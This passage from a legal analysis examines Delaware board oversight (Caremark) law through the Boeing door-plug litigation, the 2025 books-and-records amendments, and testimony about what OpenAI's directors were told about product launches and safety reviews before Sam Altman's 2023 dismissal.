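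This was a compliance claim, so the directors couldn't rely on the business-risk argument. The board knew about the order, which named specific obligations. In October 2024, Will nevertheless dismissed the suit. The directors had overseen an effort to comply, and the allegations suggested at most that the effort was flawed. To show bad faith, the stockholders needed facts from which a court could infer that the directors had deliberately allowed the violations or consciously chosen not to act.

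Suppose a regulator tells an AI developer that its incident reporting breaks the law. The board asks for a plan and receives quarterly updates that are too optimistic, but doesn't check them, and the reporting stays defective. The directors would probably win under the reasoning in *TransUnion*. They would face a serious risk of liability if the updates had made clear that nobody was carrying out the plan and they had done nothing about it. MoFo's *Red Flags Everywhere!* draws a similar lesson from *TransUnion* for boards overseeing AI: adopting a framework is only a first step, and directors who don't follow up may still be liable if their failure reflects bad faith.

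Board minutes can look the same whether directors made a flawed effort at oversight or a sham one. A court therefore has to infer what the directors were thinking from how often they asked about the problem, whether they set deadlines, and what they did when managers missed them. Directors who want to rely on *TransUnion* need a record showing that they followed up.

### An officer's duty to report upward

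The Boeing judge had left open whether officers have oversight duties. In January 2023 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that they do, and allowed a claim to proceed against David Fairhurst, the executive in charge of human resources at McDonald's. Fairhurst had allegedly harassed employees, ignored signs of widespread misconduct, and helped create a culture that tolerated sexual harassment. The CLS Blue Sky Blog's *duty of oversight* page lists a commentary on the ruling.

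Laster reasoned that directors depend on officers for information, and that officers are usually better placed to spot trouble. An officer must therefore make a good-faith effort to obtain the information needed to do the job, and must deal with red flags or report them upward. The duty normally covers the officer's own area, which is the whole company for a chief executive and mainly finance for a finance chief. A sufficiently serious red flag might oblige an officer to speak up about someone else's area. As with directors, the plaintiff must show bad faith.

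For a head of safety or security at an AI developer, the oversight duty would mean having a working way to learn about failed evaluations and incidents, and taking serious ones to the chief executive or the board. If the head of safety reports a problem and the chief executive refuses to act, the report is good evidence that the head of safety met the duty. It is less clear whether reporting to the chief executive is enough when the chief executive is the problem, and an officer in that position would be safer if they could report directly to a board committee. The ruling exposes an officer who knowingly buries a warning to liability, but it doesn't treat an honest mistake about how serious a test result was as bad faith.

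A company can give someone the title "head of safety" without appointing that person as an officer, in which case the McDonald's ruling may not directly apply. A developer that wants the oversight duty to apply to the role could formally appoint that person as an officer.

In practice, stockholders have trouble enforcing oversight duties. In March 2023 Laster dismissed the claims against McDonald's directors, who had responded to the harassment problem. He then dismissed the claim against Fairhurst because an impartial board could decide for itself whether to sue him. The claims against the officers in the first Boeing case failed for much the same reason. The duty probably helps boards discipline executives more than it helps stockholders sue them.

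### What stockholders may now inspect

All these claims depend on what stockholders can find out before they sue. The 2025 amendments to Section 220 took effect in March of that year, though Sidley's *Delaware Adopts Significant Changes to Its General Corporation Law* (2025) notes that they don't cover demands made on or before 17 February. The law now defines "books and records" with a list, which includes:

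- the charter and bylaws;
- minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials that directors received in connection with actions they took;
- minutes of stockholder meetings and the company's communications to stockholders, both for the past three years;
- annual financial statements;
- questionnaires about directors' independence.

Delaware's list of corporate records that stockholders can inspect doesn't include emails and messages. Courts used to let stockholders inspect them when board papers and other formal records weren't enough (Mondaq, *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records*, 2025). Now a stockholder must show a "compelling need" and produce "clear and convincing evidence" to get them (Micheletti, Parker and Rosenello, *New Day, New Rules*, 2026). The company can also redact anything not specifically related to the stockholder's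 purpose. Any records it hands over count as part of a later complaint on the same subject, so a judge can check a damaging quotation against the rest of the document.

If a company has no minutes of a board meeting, the amended section lets the court order it to produce the functional equivalent, to the extent that the stockholder's purpose requires it. That might be a director's notes or the emails in which the board made its decision. A company with proper minutes usually doesn't have to produce anything more, which gives boards a good reason to keep them.

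Delaware's 2025 amendment to its books-and-records statute gives boards less reason to keep detailed minutes. A board could record that it "discussed model safety" and hold the substantive debate by text message, which stockholders would now struggle to obtain. Thin minutes are still risky, because courts can probably still infer, at least from gaps in board papers, that a discussion didn't happen, as Vice Chancellor Zurn did in Boeing. A company remains free to volunteer a document that helps its directors. Morrison Foerster advises boards to have the minutes show in summary form that directors discussed AI red flags, asked questions and directed action.

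Boards often receive safety reports for information and don't vote on them, so a company might argue that such a report falls outside the list because the board didn't receive it "in connection with actions." That would be a problem for a stockholder whose whole complaint is that the directors read a warning and took no action. The minutes might mention the report but may not show how alarming it was.

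Few significant rulings had interpreted the amendments by July 2026, according to Micheletti and colleagues. They attribute this to a constitutional challenge to a companion change on conflicts of interest. The Delaware Supreme Court rejected that challenge in February 2026, in an appeal that did not contest the Section 220 changes. Micheletti and colleagues, of the law firm Skadden, welcome the Section 220 changes as an end to inspection disputes that took months and resembled full litigation. McDermott (2025) warned before the bill passed that it would take away "a potent tool" for uncovering wrongdoing by boards.

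The changes will probably hurt claims against officers most, because the evidence that an executive knew of a danger and kept it from the board is usually in emails. For example, much of what happened with the warnings inside Boeing would be harder to piece together under the new law. Claims that a board had no reporting system will probably suffer less, because they rely mostly on the board's own minutes and papers, which stockholders can still get.

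### How high the bar should be

There is no reliable survival rate for oversight claims. Glasscock wrote that they had "bloomed like dandelions after a warm spring rain" since *Marchand*, but he gave no figures. Counting famous rulings is little help, because it favors cases that changed the law or nearly did, and it omits stockholders who inspected the records and decided not to sue. Morris James' *Court of Chancery Finds That Complaint Fails To Adequately Plead Caremark Claim* gives no percentage, but reports that the claims that survived had generally involved violations of law or regulation. Fewer claims reach trial than survive dismissal.

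The argument for a high bar starts with hindsight bias. After almost any disaster, someone can find an email that predicted it, and a court that sees only that email will underestimate how many other warnings came to nothing. An AI developer's staff may raise hundreds of concerns about a model, most of which turn out to be minor. If directors were liable whenever a concern proved correct, they might avoid useful risks, or refuse to serve at all, as Allen feared in *Caremark*. Zurn applied the same caution in August 2026, when she dismissed the second Boeing suit and wrote that directors aren't liable merely because a general risk occurred.

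This argument is strongest when a court would have to judge the quality of a decision, and much weaker when the question is whether the board ever discussed the subject. A judge can check whether the board held those discussions without relying on hindsight, and a software company that depended on its customers' trust had plenty of reason to discuss security before anyone attacked it. The worry about recruiting directors also looks overstated while insurers pay the settlements, as they did for Boeing and Meta, although being sued still takes up directors' time and hurts their reputations.

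A low standard for what counts as a system also gives boards little reason to do more than the minimum. After *SolarWinds*, a cautious lawyer could tell a board that a committee charter and an occasional briefing will probably be enough where no specific law applies. That may be tolerable when stockholders bear most of the loss, but it is harder to defend when a failure could injure people who never bought shares, because the directors are then weighing the company's profits against harm to others. The standard is usually defended on the grounds that Caremark exists to protect the company and that regulators should protect everyone else. I find that persuasive as an account of what Delaware law is for, but it means the duty will be weakest for the AI risks that legislatures haven't yet addressed.

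## The second Boeing case, 2024 to 2026

In January 2024, a panel came off a Boeing 737 MAX in flight, two years and two months after the company's directors signed a settlement that required safety reporting to the board. In August 2026, Morgan Zurn dismissed a second suit against the board. She had allowed stockholders to sue Boeing's directors five years earlier, and although she had since joined the Delaware Supreme Court, she sat in the Court of Chancery again to decide this case. Because the same judge examined the same company before and after its reforms, the two cases are about as close to a test of such a reporting system as Delaware law provides, though they involve only one company.

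Three public pension funds from Ohio and Oklahoma sued 25 current and former Boeing directors and officers. Before suing, the funds used Section 220 to get board and committee papers, and they described the contents over ninety-five pages of their complaint. The defendants added well over a hundred exhibits. The case ended on a motion to dismiss, so no witness testified about how the directors used the papers.

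Before the ruling, Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Faces Boeing Again in 'Repeat Offender' Suit* (2026) described the theory that directors should face stiffer liability when misconduct and reform are followed by a new failure.

### What reached the directors after the reforms

According to Zurn, the board met at least every two months and discussed airplane safety each time. At every meeting, managers of the commercial aircraft division reported on safety and quality risks alongside production targets. The chief aerospace safety officer gave a separate presentation twice a year.

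The Aerospace Safety Committee, whose members had relevant expertise, met at least 23 times between January 2022 and July 2024. Judging by the order of the exhibits, about eight of those meetings came after the panel failed, which leaves about fifteen in the two years before. Much of what the committee read came from Boeing's safety management system, a company-wide process for finding hazards and reducing them. It received four kinds of report:

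- Risk register reports gave figures on known safety and quality risks, such as faulty manufacturing records and debris left in aircraft, and described the work to reduce them.
- In-service safety reports covered recent incidents, Boeing's response and its view of the root causes.
- Implementation reports followed the progress of the safety management system, including Speak Up, a channel for employees' safety concerns.
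- Special attention reports dealt with matters that needed the committee's attention, such as the amount of work that Boeing had to redo.

Boeing aimed to use the in-service reports to tell directors about a significant incident or regulatory action within 24 hours of learning of it, or as soon as reasonably practicable.

The audit committee also had clearer duties. It monitored compliance with FAA rules and with the 2021 agreement that suspended Boeing's criminal prosecution, and it received an annual report on the main compliance risks. The papers were specific in places. One report on debris gave counts per aircraft and described an exercise in which Boeing left objects in aircraft to see whether inspectors would find them.

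### Four missing bolts

Alaska Airlines Flight 1282 left Portland, Oregon, on 5 January 2024 with 177 people on board. At just under 15,000 feet it lost a door plug, a panel about 29 inches wide and 59 inches high that fills an unused exit opening in the fuselage. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries, and the pilots landed safely.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the failure to Boeing's factory in Renton. Spirit AeroSystems, the supplier that builds about 70% of each 737 MAX, had delivered the fuselage with defective rivets. To reach them, Boeing workers had to open the door plug and remove four bolts that stopped it from sliding upward. Workers replaced the rivets and closed the plug, but nobody put the bolts back. The NTSB's *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282*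 (2025) explains that the plug then moved up fractions of an inch over several flights until it came free. A routine check before take-off would not have revealed the movement.

Boeing required workers to create a removal record whenever they disturbed a part that inspectors had already accepted. The record listed what they had removed and which inspections had to follow its reinstallation. Nobody created one for the door plug, so no inspector knew to check it. Workers rarely opened door plugs, and nobody on duty had experience doing so. None of the staff said they knew who had opened this one.

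The investigators thought the problem went well beyond one shift. Boeing's instructions for removing parts were hard to use, and employees had failed to follow them for at least ten years. Boeing had made corrections that the FAA accepted, but they hadn't worked. The NTSB gave the probable cause as Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight, with weak FAA surveillance as a contributing factor.

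Within hours of the accident, the FAA grounded 171 aircraft, and later that month it capped production of the 737 MAX at 38 a month. Boeing (2025) reported in its third-quarter results that it had agreed with the FAA in October 2025 to raise the rate to 42. A special FAA audit of Boeing, completed in March 2024, identified 97 alleged instances of noncompliance, some of them breaches of quality control rules at Boeing and Spirit. The Justice Department concluded that Boeing had broken its 2021 agreement. A federal judge rejected the resulting plea deal, partly because he couldn't tell what Boeing had done to break the 2021 agreement. In May 2025 the department and Boeing signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, which required Boeing to pay another $444.5 million to the families of people killed in the 2018 and 2019 crashes.

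### How near the reports came to the cause

The funds argued that the board had seen dozens of red flags. Some of the reports came much closer than others to matching the NTSB's findings.

| Subject | What directors heard before the accident | Connection to the missing bolts |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier defects and rework | Spirit was sending flawed fuselages, Boeing planned about twelve repair stations, and rework had risen since 2022 | Workers took the bolts out to repair Spirit's rivets |
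| Inexperienced staff | Boeing had lost skilled workers in the pandemic and was struggling to recruit | Nobody on duty had opened or closed a door plug before |
| Removal records | The FAA had sent letters of investigation and notices of corrective action, on subjects the reports didn't identify | Nobody created the record that would have prompted an inspection |
| Stamping, in which employees sign off a manufacturing step as complete | Violations held "steady" from 2021 to 2023 | A related weakness in record-keeping, but a different violation |
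| Debris, tool control, unapproved parts, and retaliation against staff who do certification work for the FAA | Regular figures, audit findings and allegations | The funds alleged none |

The removal records matter most, because the missing record was the point at which Boeing's own safeguard failed. The annual compliance reports for 2022 and 2023 mentioned the FAA's letters and notices. The funds inferred the subject of some of these from the later plea agreement, which stated that the FAA had taken numerous actions since 2019 over Boeing's policy on removals. Zurn thought this was hindsight. Nothing in the complaint showed that the directors knew of those particular actions or their subject, or that the policy was inadequate.

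In the first Boeing case, the warnings allegedly never reached the board. In this case some information did, but with so little detail that it was unlikely to alarm anyone. A curious director could have asked what the FAA's letters were about, and a good committee probably should have. But failing to ask is at most careless, unless the director suspected the answer and did not want to hear it.

A report of ten years of trouble with removals and failed corrections would have been far better evidence against the directors than the vague one they received. Similarly, a board paper at an AI developer would be weaker evidence against its directors if it recorded that "several evaluations required follow-up" without naming the capability or the model. The funds could have tried to argue that the board had accepted in bad faith a reporting system that left out such details. Debevoise's *Delaware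 Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) notes that the funds didn't claim Boeing lacked a reporting system, so the ruling concerns only the second prong.

### Why the suit failed

The funds hadn't asked the board to sue, so they had to show demand futility. They had sued ten of the twelve directors and argued mainly that those ten had ignored red flags in bad faith.

Under the test Zurn set out, a red flag must signal lawbreaking or serious harm so plainly that ignoring it implies conscious disregard of duty. It must also point to misconduct similar to what later caused the harm, so that a court can say the board's inaction helped cause that harm. For example, a warning about wing fasteners is not a red flag for a missing door bolt just because both concern loose parts.

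Zurn treated the reports on hiring, supplier defects and rework as business risk. It isn't illegal to have new staff, repair a flawed part or do a job out of sequence. The NTSB had written that a manufacturer of such a complex product should expect to adjust its plans at times. Zurn accepted the funds' point that these conditions can lead to mistakes, but said that updates on general risks may show that a reporting system is working.

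The distinction is less clear here than it was at Citigroup. Federal rules govern how Boeing builds aircraft, and a factory full of inexperienced workers repairing defective fuselages is more likely to break those rules. A director who hears about such conditions has some reason to worry about violations. But the funds needed a report to directors that described violations, not just conditions that make them likely, and for most of these subjects they didn't have one.

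The ruling is hardest to accept on stamping, because the directors knew that employees were wrongly certifying work as complete. Managers told them about two corrective plans, and in 2022 about an extensive analysis of the causes, new training and simpler instructions. According to the 2023 report, these efforts had "not yet show[n] meaningful improvement". Zurn read this as a risk that managers were repeatedly trying to reduce, rather than persistent lawbreaking that required the board to step in. Her reasoning follows *TransUnion*, in which a flawed effort to comply was not bad faith.

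After three years without improvement, directors should surely ask for a different plan or a deadline. Still, it's difficult to conclude from this that they wanted the violations to continue. The stamping problem also didn't cause the bolts to be removed, so the claim would have had trouble with causation even if Zurn had judged the board's response more strictly. She rejected the reports on debris, tools, unapproved parts and retaliation solely because the funds hadn't alleged that any of these contributed to the accident. She thought the complaint as a whole showed yellow flags at most.

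She objected more broadly to treating nearly every safety update as a warning that the board had ignored. That approach, she wrote, could turn Boeing's reporting "from a best practice into evidence of disloyalty". If each report increased a board's risk of liability, a well-advised board would ask for as few as it could get away with. The funds' approach would also make it impossible to tell an urgent warning from a routine one. But this reasoning does not make the volume of reports a defence. A specific report of serious lawbreaking would still be a red flag even if it arrived on page 200 of a board pack, at least for a director who read it and did nothing.

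Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling departs from other recent ones. *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, by Yim, Cohen and colleagues, contrasts the ruling with a 2025 decision about Regions Bank. In the Regions case, Chancellor Kathaleen McCormick held that several warnings could together amount to a red flag even if none did alone. She also inferred bad faith from a year-and-a-half delay in ending an illegal practice.

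Zurn mostly sorted Boeing's reports by subject and rejected them one group at a time. The door plug accident involved several of those subjects, because a supplier's defect led to rework that inexperienced staff did and nobody recorded. A court that followed McCormick's approach might have asked whether directors should have connected these problems, but the result would probably have been the same. The bank's directors had allegedly chosen to keep earning money from the illegal practice while they looked for a replacement, and Yim and colleagues acknowledge that nobody showed Boeing's board had made a comparable choice.

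The funds came closest to alleging such a choice with their second theory, that the board had approved production targets Boeing couldn't meet safely or legally. They relied on the case of Massey Energy, a coal company whose chief executive allegedly broke mine safety laws deliberately to save money. Zurn found nothing similar here. The funds didn't claim that the targets themselves broke any law, and their own complaint described delays to them. By December 2022, when managers rated staffing, quality, the supply chain and factory health as yellow or red risks, they had moved the goal of 38 aircraft a month from the end of 2022 to the middle of 2023.

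The claims against thirteen officers also failed, because the board could decide impartially whether to pursue them. As in 2021, the court did not rule on the conduct of the people who ran the factories.

### Did the reforms work?

Debevoise says the decision shows the value of an engaged board, and calls the opinion one of the most detailed accounts a Delaware court has given of adequate oversight. Wachtell Lipton (2026) draws the same lesson, that a documented good-faith effort protects directors. Nelles, Traps and colleagues agree in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability*, though their firm represents Boeing and the defendants.

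The contrast with 2018 supports them. The board first discussed the Lion Air crash at a scheduled meeting seven weeks after it happened. After the door plug failed, the Aerospace Safety Committee met within a day. It met again on 10 and 12 January to consider whether the first inspections pointed to wider production problems, and some of its members were due to join a factory inspection, which took place on 18 January. The board had also acted before the accident by approving a $100 million investment in Spirit in October 2023, after months of hearing about Spirit's defects.

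That investment is the clearest step the opinion attributes to the board itself before the accident. Managers took most of the other steps, including writing the corrective plans, running the training and adjusting the schedule. Larkin, Bookout and Bannon write in *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* that the board agreed to slow production, but the presentation Zurn relied on records the delay as management's decision. This is not a legal criticism of the directors, who are supposed to supervise rather than run factories. But it means there is good evidence that Boeing's directors were informed, and much less that the information led them to change anything. Meeting promptly after an accident that was already national news is also a fairly easy test of a reporting system.

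On safety, the evidence better supports the less flattering reading. Jennifer Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said that the deficiencies "should have been evident" to Boeing and the FAA and were therefore preventable, according to CBS News. Employees had struggled with the instructions for removing parts since well before the first MAX crash. Boeing's safety management system, which was still in development when the company built the Alaska aircraft, hadn't identified the danger. A committee that relies on such a system mostly hears about hazards that employees have already recognised and reported. Holding more than 23 meetings wouldn't have helped much if the papers for each one had omitted the same hazards.

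The employee channels could in principle have filled that gap, since a mechanic who found the removal rules unworkable could have reported that through Speak Up or to the ombudsperson. An update in December 2023 told directors that Speak Up had received fewer reports that year than in 2022. Reports may have fallen because employees had less to complain about or because fewer of them thought complaining was worthwhile, and the number alone doesn't show which. The funds also described retaliation against several whistleblowers. Zurn set those accounts aside because the funds hadn't alleged that the board knew of them.

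The committee's repeated questions about debris and rework may have led employees to catch some defects, though nobody can count them. The FAA also missed the pattern, despite having far more access to the factory than any director. The cause this time was a manufacturing lapse rather than a flawed software design, so the board hadn't failed to fix the problem that caused the first crashes. But the ruling isn't evidence that the system made aircraft safer, because Zurn wasn't asked to decide that. She decided that directors who received these reports, and saw managers responding to them, hadn't acted in bad faith, which can be true even if the reports missed a serious fault.

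### The appeal and the federal suits

Zurn dismissed the suit with prejudice, so the funds can't file the same claims again. Corso (2026), in *Pension Funds Appeal Boeing Safety Suit To Del. High Court*, reported on 18 November that the three funds were asking the Delaware Supreme Court to revive the case. Zurn now sits on that court but presumably won't hear an appeal from her own decision. Until the court rules, boards should be cautious about treating her account of red flags as settled.

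The directors also face claims in a federal court in Virginia over what Boeing told investors about safety. The funds argued that these claims, which had survived a motion to dismiss, left the directors unable to judge the Delaware suit impartially. Zurn disagreed because the federal order contained no detailed findings about the directors' state of mind, and misleading investors about oversight is a different wrong from failing to oversee.

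In a separate class action, a federal appeals court ruled in July 2026 that investors couldn't sue as a group for now because they hadn't offered a suitable way to calculate damages for everyone (Stempel, 2026, *US appeals court decertifies Boeing class action stemming from MAX 9 blowout*). The funds' own federal suit had gone further. Both sides had finished collecting documents and testimony before the court paused it to await an appeal in a related case, according to BFA, one of the firms representing the funds. If the funds' suit reaches trial, the directors may have to explain under oath what they thought of the reports.

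## What OpenAI's directors were told, 2022 to 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" (quoted in Harrison Dupré 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman had his job back within five days.

Much of the public evidence about what the directors knew comes from *Musk v. OpenAI*, which went to trial in a federal court in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs a competitor, accused its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. Former directors and executives gave evidence under oath, whereas the judge in the Boeing cases ruled before any witness had testified. However, the Oakland court never decided whose account was right.

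OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and from 2019 its board also controlled a for-profit subsidiary that raised money and sold products. In November 2023 three of the six directors were executives: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, a researcher on AI policy; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. When Toner and McCauley say nobody told the board something, they mean nobody told the outside directors, because the executive directors often knew already.

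### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Toner testified that she found out from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), covering the trial for *The Verge*, reported that this didn't surprise her because she was "used to the board not being very informed". Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026) reports that she described the launch as one of several major developments that directors routinely didn't hear about.

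Shivon Zilis, also a director at the time, said the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication". Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* notes that she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, which is a reason to treat her evidence with care. But Toner had told the same story on a podcast two years before the trial, and McCauley's testimony is consistent with it.

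Altman disputed Toner's account in May 2024, soon after the podcast, in an interview for a United Nations conference on AI. He said OpenAI had considered ChatGPT a low-key research preview, that the underlying model had been available for about eight months, and that management had talked a lot with the board about its release plans. Both accounts could be true, since directors can hear about a general plan for releasing models and still learn about a particular release from Twitter.

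The episode is fairly weak evidence about safety in particular. Boards don't normally approve each product, and hardly anyone at OpenAI expected this one to become so popular. But it suggests that the outside directors couldn't count on hearing about a public release beforehand. Either the board had no rule requiring management to give notice, the kind of gap the Delaware Supreme Court criticised at Blue Bell, or its rule didn't work.

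### The test in India

OpenAI and its main investor, Microsoft, had a joint Deployment Safety Board, a panel of staff from both companies that reviewed models before release. Despite its name, it wasn't a board of directors. In India in 2022, Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine that used the then-unreleased GPT-4 before the panel had approved it. US legislators Warren and Trahan raised the test in a letter to Altman, noting that Microsoft first denied it and later confirmed it.

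Some OpenAI employees knew about the test. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, made it public through the *New York Times* in June 2024, after he had left the company. Microsoft then confirmed that it had included results from an early version of GPT-4 in Bing without the panel's prior review.

The outside directors had heard about the missed review much earlier, but not from management. According to *The Optimist*, journalist Keach Hagey's 2025 biography of Altman, an employee mentioned it to one of them in the hallway after a six-hour board meeting in the winter of 2022. Neither Altman nor Brockman had brought it up in the meeting. Hagey's account is reporting rather than testimony. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* lists the test among the red flags that led the directors to fire Altman.

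Microsoft has admitted the facts about the test, so they are no longer in serious dispute. Altman's part is less clear. Microsoft ran the test, so the complaint against him is that he didn't tell the board about it, and that depends on when he found out. If he knew before the meeting, it's hard to think of a good reason for not mentioning the test. The panel was OpenAI's main formal check on a release, and this was the first time anyone had made GPT-4 available to the public.

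### What directors heard about safety reviews

Toner's most serious allegation, made on the 2024 podcast, was that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the few formal safety processes OpenAI had, and that this made it practically impossible for directors to know how well those processes were working.

In an example Hagey gives, also from the winter of 2022, Altman told the board that the Deployment Safety Board had approved three potentially controversial additions to GPT-4. Toner asked for proof and found that it had approved only one. This is more troubling than the silence about ChatGPT, because an incorrect report of approval gives directors a reason to stop asking, while a director who hears nothing may at least know that she is uninformed.

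The other example came from Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. In a video deposition played to the jury, she said Altman had told her that the legal department had decided a new model didn't need to go before the safety panel. She checked with Jason Kwon, then the general counsel. When a lawyer asked whether Altman had told the truth, she answered "no". The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to a *New Yorker* investigation that *Ex-OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Testifies About Sam Altman Allegedly Lying to Her* cites. OpenAI announced the model on 6 November 2023, eleven days before the board dismissed Altman.

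Press reports sometimes merge this episode with the Indian one. According to at least one, McCauley testified that Altman misled people about a review of GPT-4 Turbo before a launch in India. They are probably separate events, because the Bing test in India was about a year before OpenAI announced GPT-4 Turbo. The allegations also differ. The directors allegedly didn't hear that the Bing test had missed a review, whereas with GPT-4 Turbo, Altman allegedly made a false statement to another executive, which reached the board only when colleagues passed it on.

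Murati now runs a competing AI company, and she described her criticism of Altman as "completely management related", which counts against reading her testimony as a warning about a dangerous model. The alleged statement is still just as important to a board, because directors can't supervise a safety review if the chief executive can avoid it by citing legal advice that nobody gave.

### From private complaints to a dismissal

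The outside directors got most of their information about Altman's conduct privately, in the autumn of 2023. According to Robertson and Lopatto, Toner testified that the process started when Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns. She said the board acted on a pattern of behaviour, including problems with "honesty and candor", rather than any single event.

Sutskever said in his deposition that the three outside directors asked him to collect screenshots to support his claims. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. He put them into a long document for the directors. It opened by accusing Altman of consistently lying. He didn't give Altman a copy because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away.

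The document was a risky way to learn about a chief executive, because much of it was one colleague's account of what another had experienced. Asked later what he had learned from the affair, Sutskever mentioned the importance of firsthand knowledge. Within three days of the dismissal he said publicly that he regretted his part in it, and he signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return.

In October 2023 Toner co-published a paper that compared OpenAI's approach to safety unfavourably with that of its competitor Anthropic. She said that Altman then lied to other directors to get her off the board, when the board was already seriously discussing whether to fire him (Fortune, 2024). According to McCauley, one of the lies was that she wanted Toner gone.

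McCauley sorted her concerns about Altman into "buckets": resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior staff. Piedmont Exedra, a local news site whose reporter was in court, quotes her as saying, "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". She also spoke of a toxic culture in which others copied his dishonesty. *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) presents these concerns as her reason for voting to remove him.

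Safety was part of the dispute, but it's hard to say how large a part. The directors worried that they would have no reliable way to find out if a model was about to hurt someone, at a time when McCauley expected the stakes for AI safety to become much higher. They don't seem to have believed that any particular model was about to do so.

### The law firm's review and OpenAI's reply

After Altman's return, OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. Two new directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw the work. The firm interviewed dozens of people, including the former directors, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the conclusions:

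- A breakdown in trust between the former board and Altman had led to the dismissal.
- The dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development, OpenAI's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners.
- The former board had broad discretion to dismiss Altman and acted within it, but his conduct did not require it to do so.
- The board acted in a hurry, without a full inquiry and without letting Altman respond.

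OpenAI has relied on the second conclusion ever since. Taylor repeated it in reply to Toner's podcast. He and Summers also wrote in *The Economist* that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" in six months of almost daily contact with the company.

The second conclusion conflicts with the former directors' accounts less than it seems to. Toner and McCauley say they lost trust in what Altman told them, partly because of what he had said about safety reviews. A lawyer could accept all of that and still write that the board had no specific concern about a product. OpenAI released only its own summary of WilmerHale's findings and didn't say in it whether Altman's statements to the board were accurate. That question matters most for judging how well the board was informed, and outsiders can't check whether WilmerHale answered it.

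The criticism of the board's haste is fair. If the directors had confronted Altman with the GPT-4 Turbo episode, he might have had an explanation, such as an honest misunderstanding with the legal department. They evidently feared that he would use any warning to stop them. That fear may have been reasonable, but it meant that the directors acted on evidence nobody had tested.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked Altman whether people he had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar. Altman replied, "I have heard people say that", according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. OpenAI's lawyers concentrated on Musk's motives. They also got Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee and a witness for Musk's side, to agree that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of Musk's AI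 company.

### What the verdict decided

On 18 May 2026 a nine-person jury unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding at once and dismissed Musk's claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Gold and Delouya, 2026, *Musk loses case against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal, but the judge suggested this would be difficult because the finding was one of fact (Tom's Hardware, *Jury throws out Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*).

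The jury decided the case on timing alone. Musk's claims could survive only if the harm he alleged occurred after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim (International Business Times Australia, *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, 2026). The jurors concluded that it occurred earlier, so they did not decide whether Altman and Brockman had breached a duty to OpenAI's charitable mission. The launch of ChatGPT and the events leading to Altman's dismissal all happened after the last of those deadlines, so the verdict doesn't help decide who was right about them.

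The judge did not intend the trial to settle these questions. ABC News quotes her telling the lawyers, before the jurors arrived, that "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence". The court admitted the evidence about the board mainly because it was relevant to Altman's credibility and to whether the nonprofit really controlled the business. That evidence is still useful, since witnesses who lie under oath risk prosecution. OpenAI won the case, as it says, but Musk is right that the court didn't clear Altman of misleading his directors.

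### Why this wasn't a Caremark case

OpenAI's nonprofit had no stockholders who could bring a derivative suit. Musk sued as a donor of $38 million, mainly for breach of charitable trust. State attorneys general normally enforce the duties of a charity's directors, and those of California and Delaware examined OpenAI's restructuring in 2025. Since that restructuring, the for-profit arm has been a public benefit corporation with stockholders, who could in principle bring a Caremark claim over later events.

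The former directors were also witnesses rather than defendants, and they said that an executive had kept information from them. The Delaware doctrine closest to that complaint is an officer's duty to report upward, which the Court of Chancery recognised in the McDonald's case. An officer who knowingly gave the board false information about a safety review would probably breach that duty, and perhaps others.

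David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, described a partly similar standard for nonprofits to the jury. He said the board oversees the officers rather than running the organisation, and that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is one of its most important jobs. Molo asked him to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely said it didn't need one. Schizer answered that a board can't accept such conduct even if the model turns out to be safe. His opinion depended on facts that Molo had yet to prove, and the jury never had to decide whether he had proved them.

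A Caremark suit could have challenged the outside directors' conduct too. By the end of 2022 they allegedly knew that Microsoft had bypassed the safety panel and that Altman had overstated the panel's approvals. They dismissed him about eleven months later, and a stockholder's lawyer would have asked what regular safety reporting they had demanded in the meantime. Under the second prong they would probably have been safe, because Toner checked what she was told and the board eventually took the strongest step available to it. Under the first, they would have needed to show that they had tried to set up a reporting system that didn't depend on what Altman chose to tell them.

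### Relying on one executive

McCauley told the court that the nonprofit board's job was to oversee the for-profit business underneath it. "Our primary way to do that was being called into question," she said, according to TechCrunch. She meant the information management gave the directors, which they no longer trusted enough to base decisions on.

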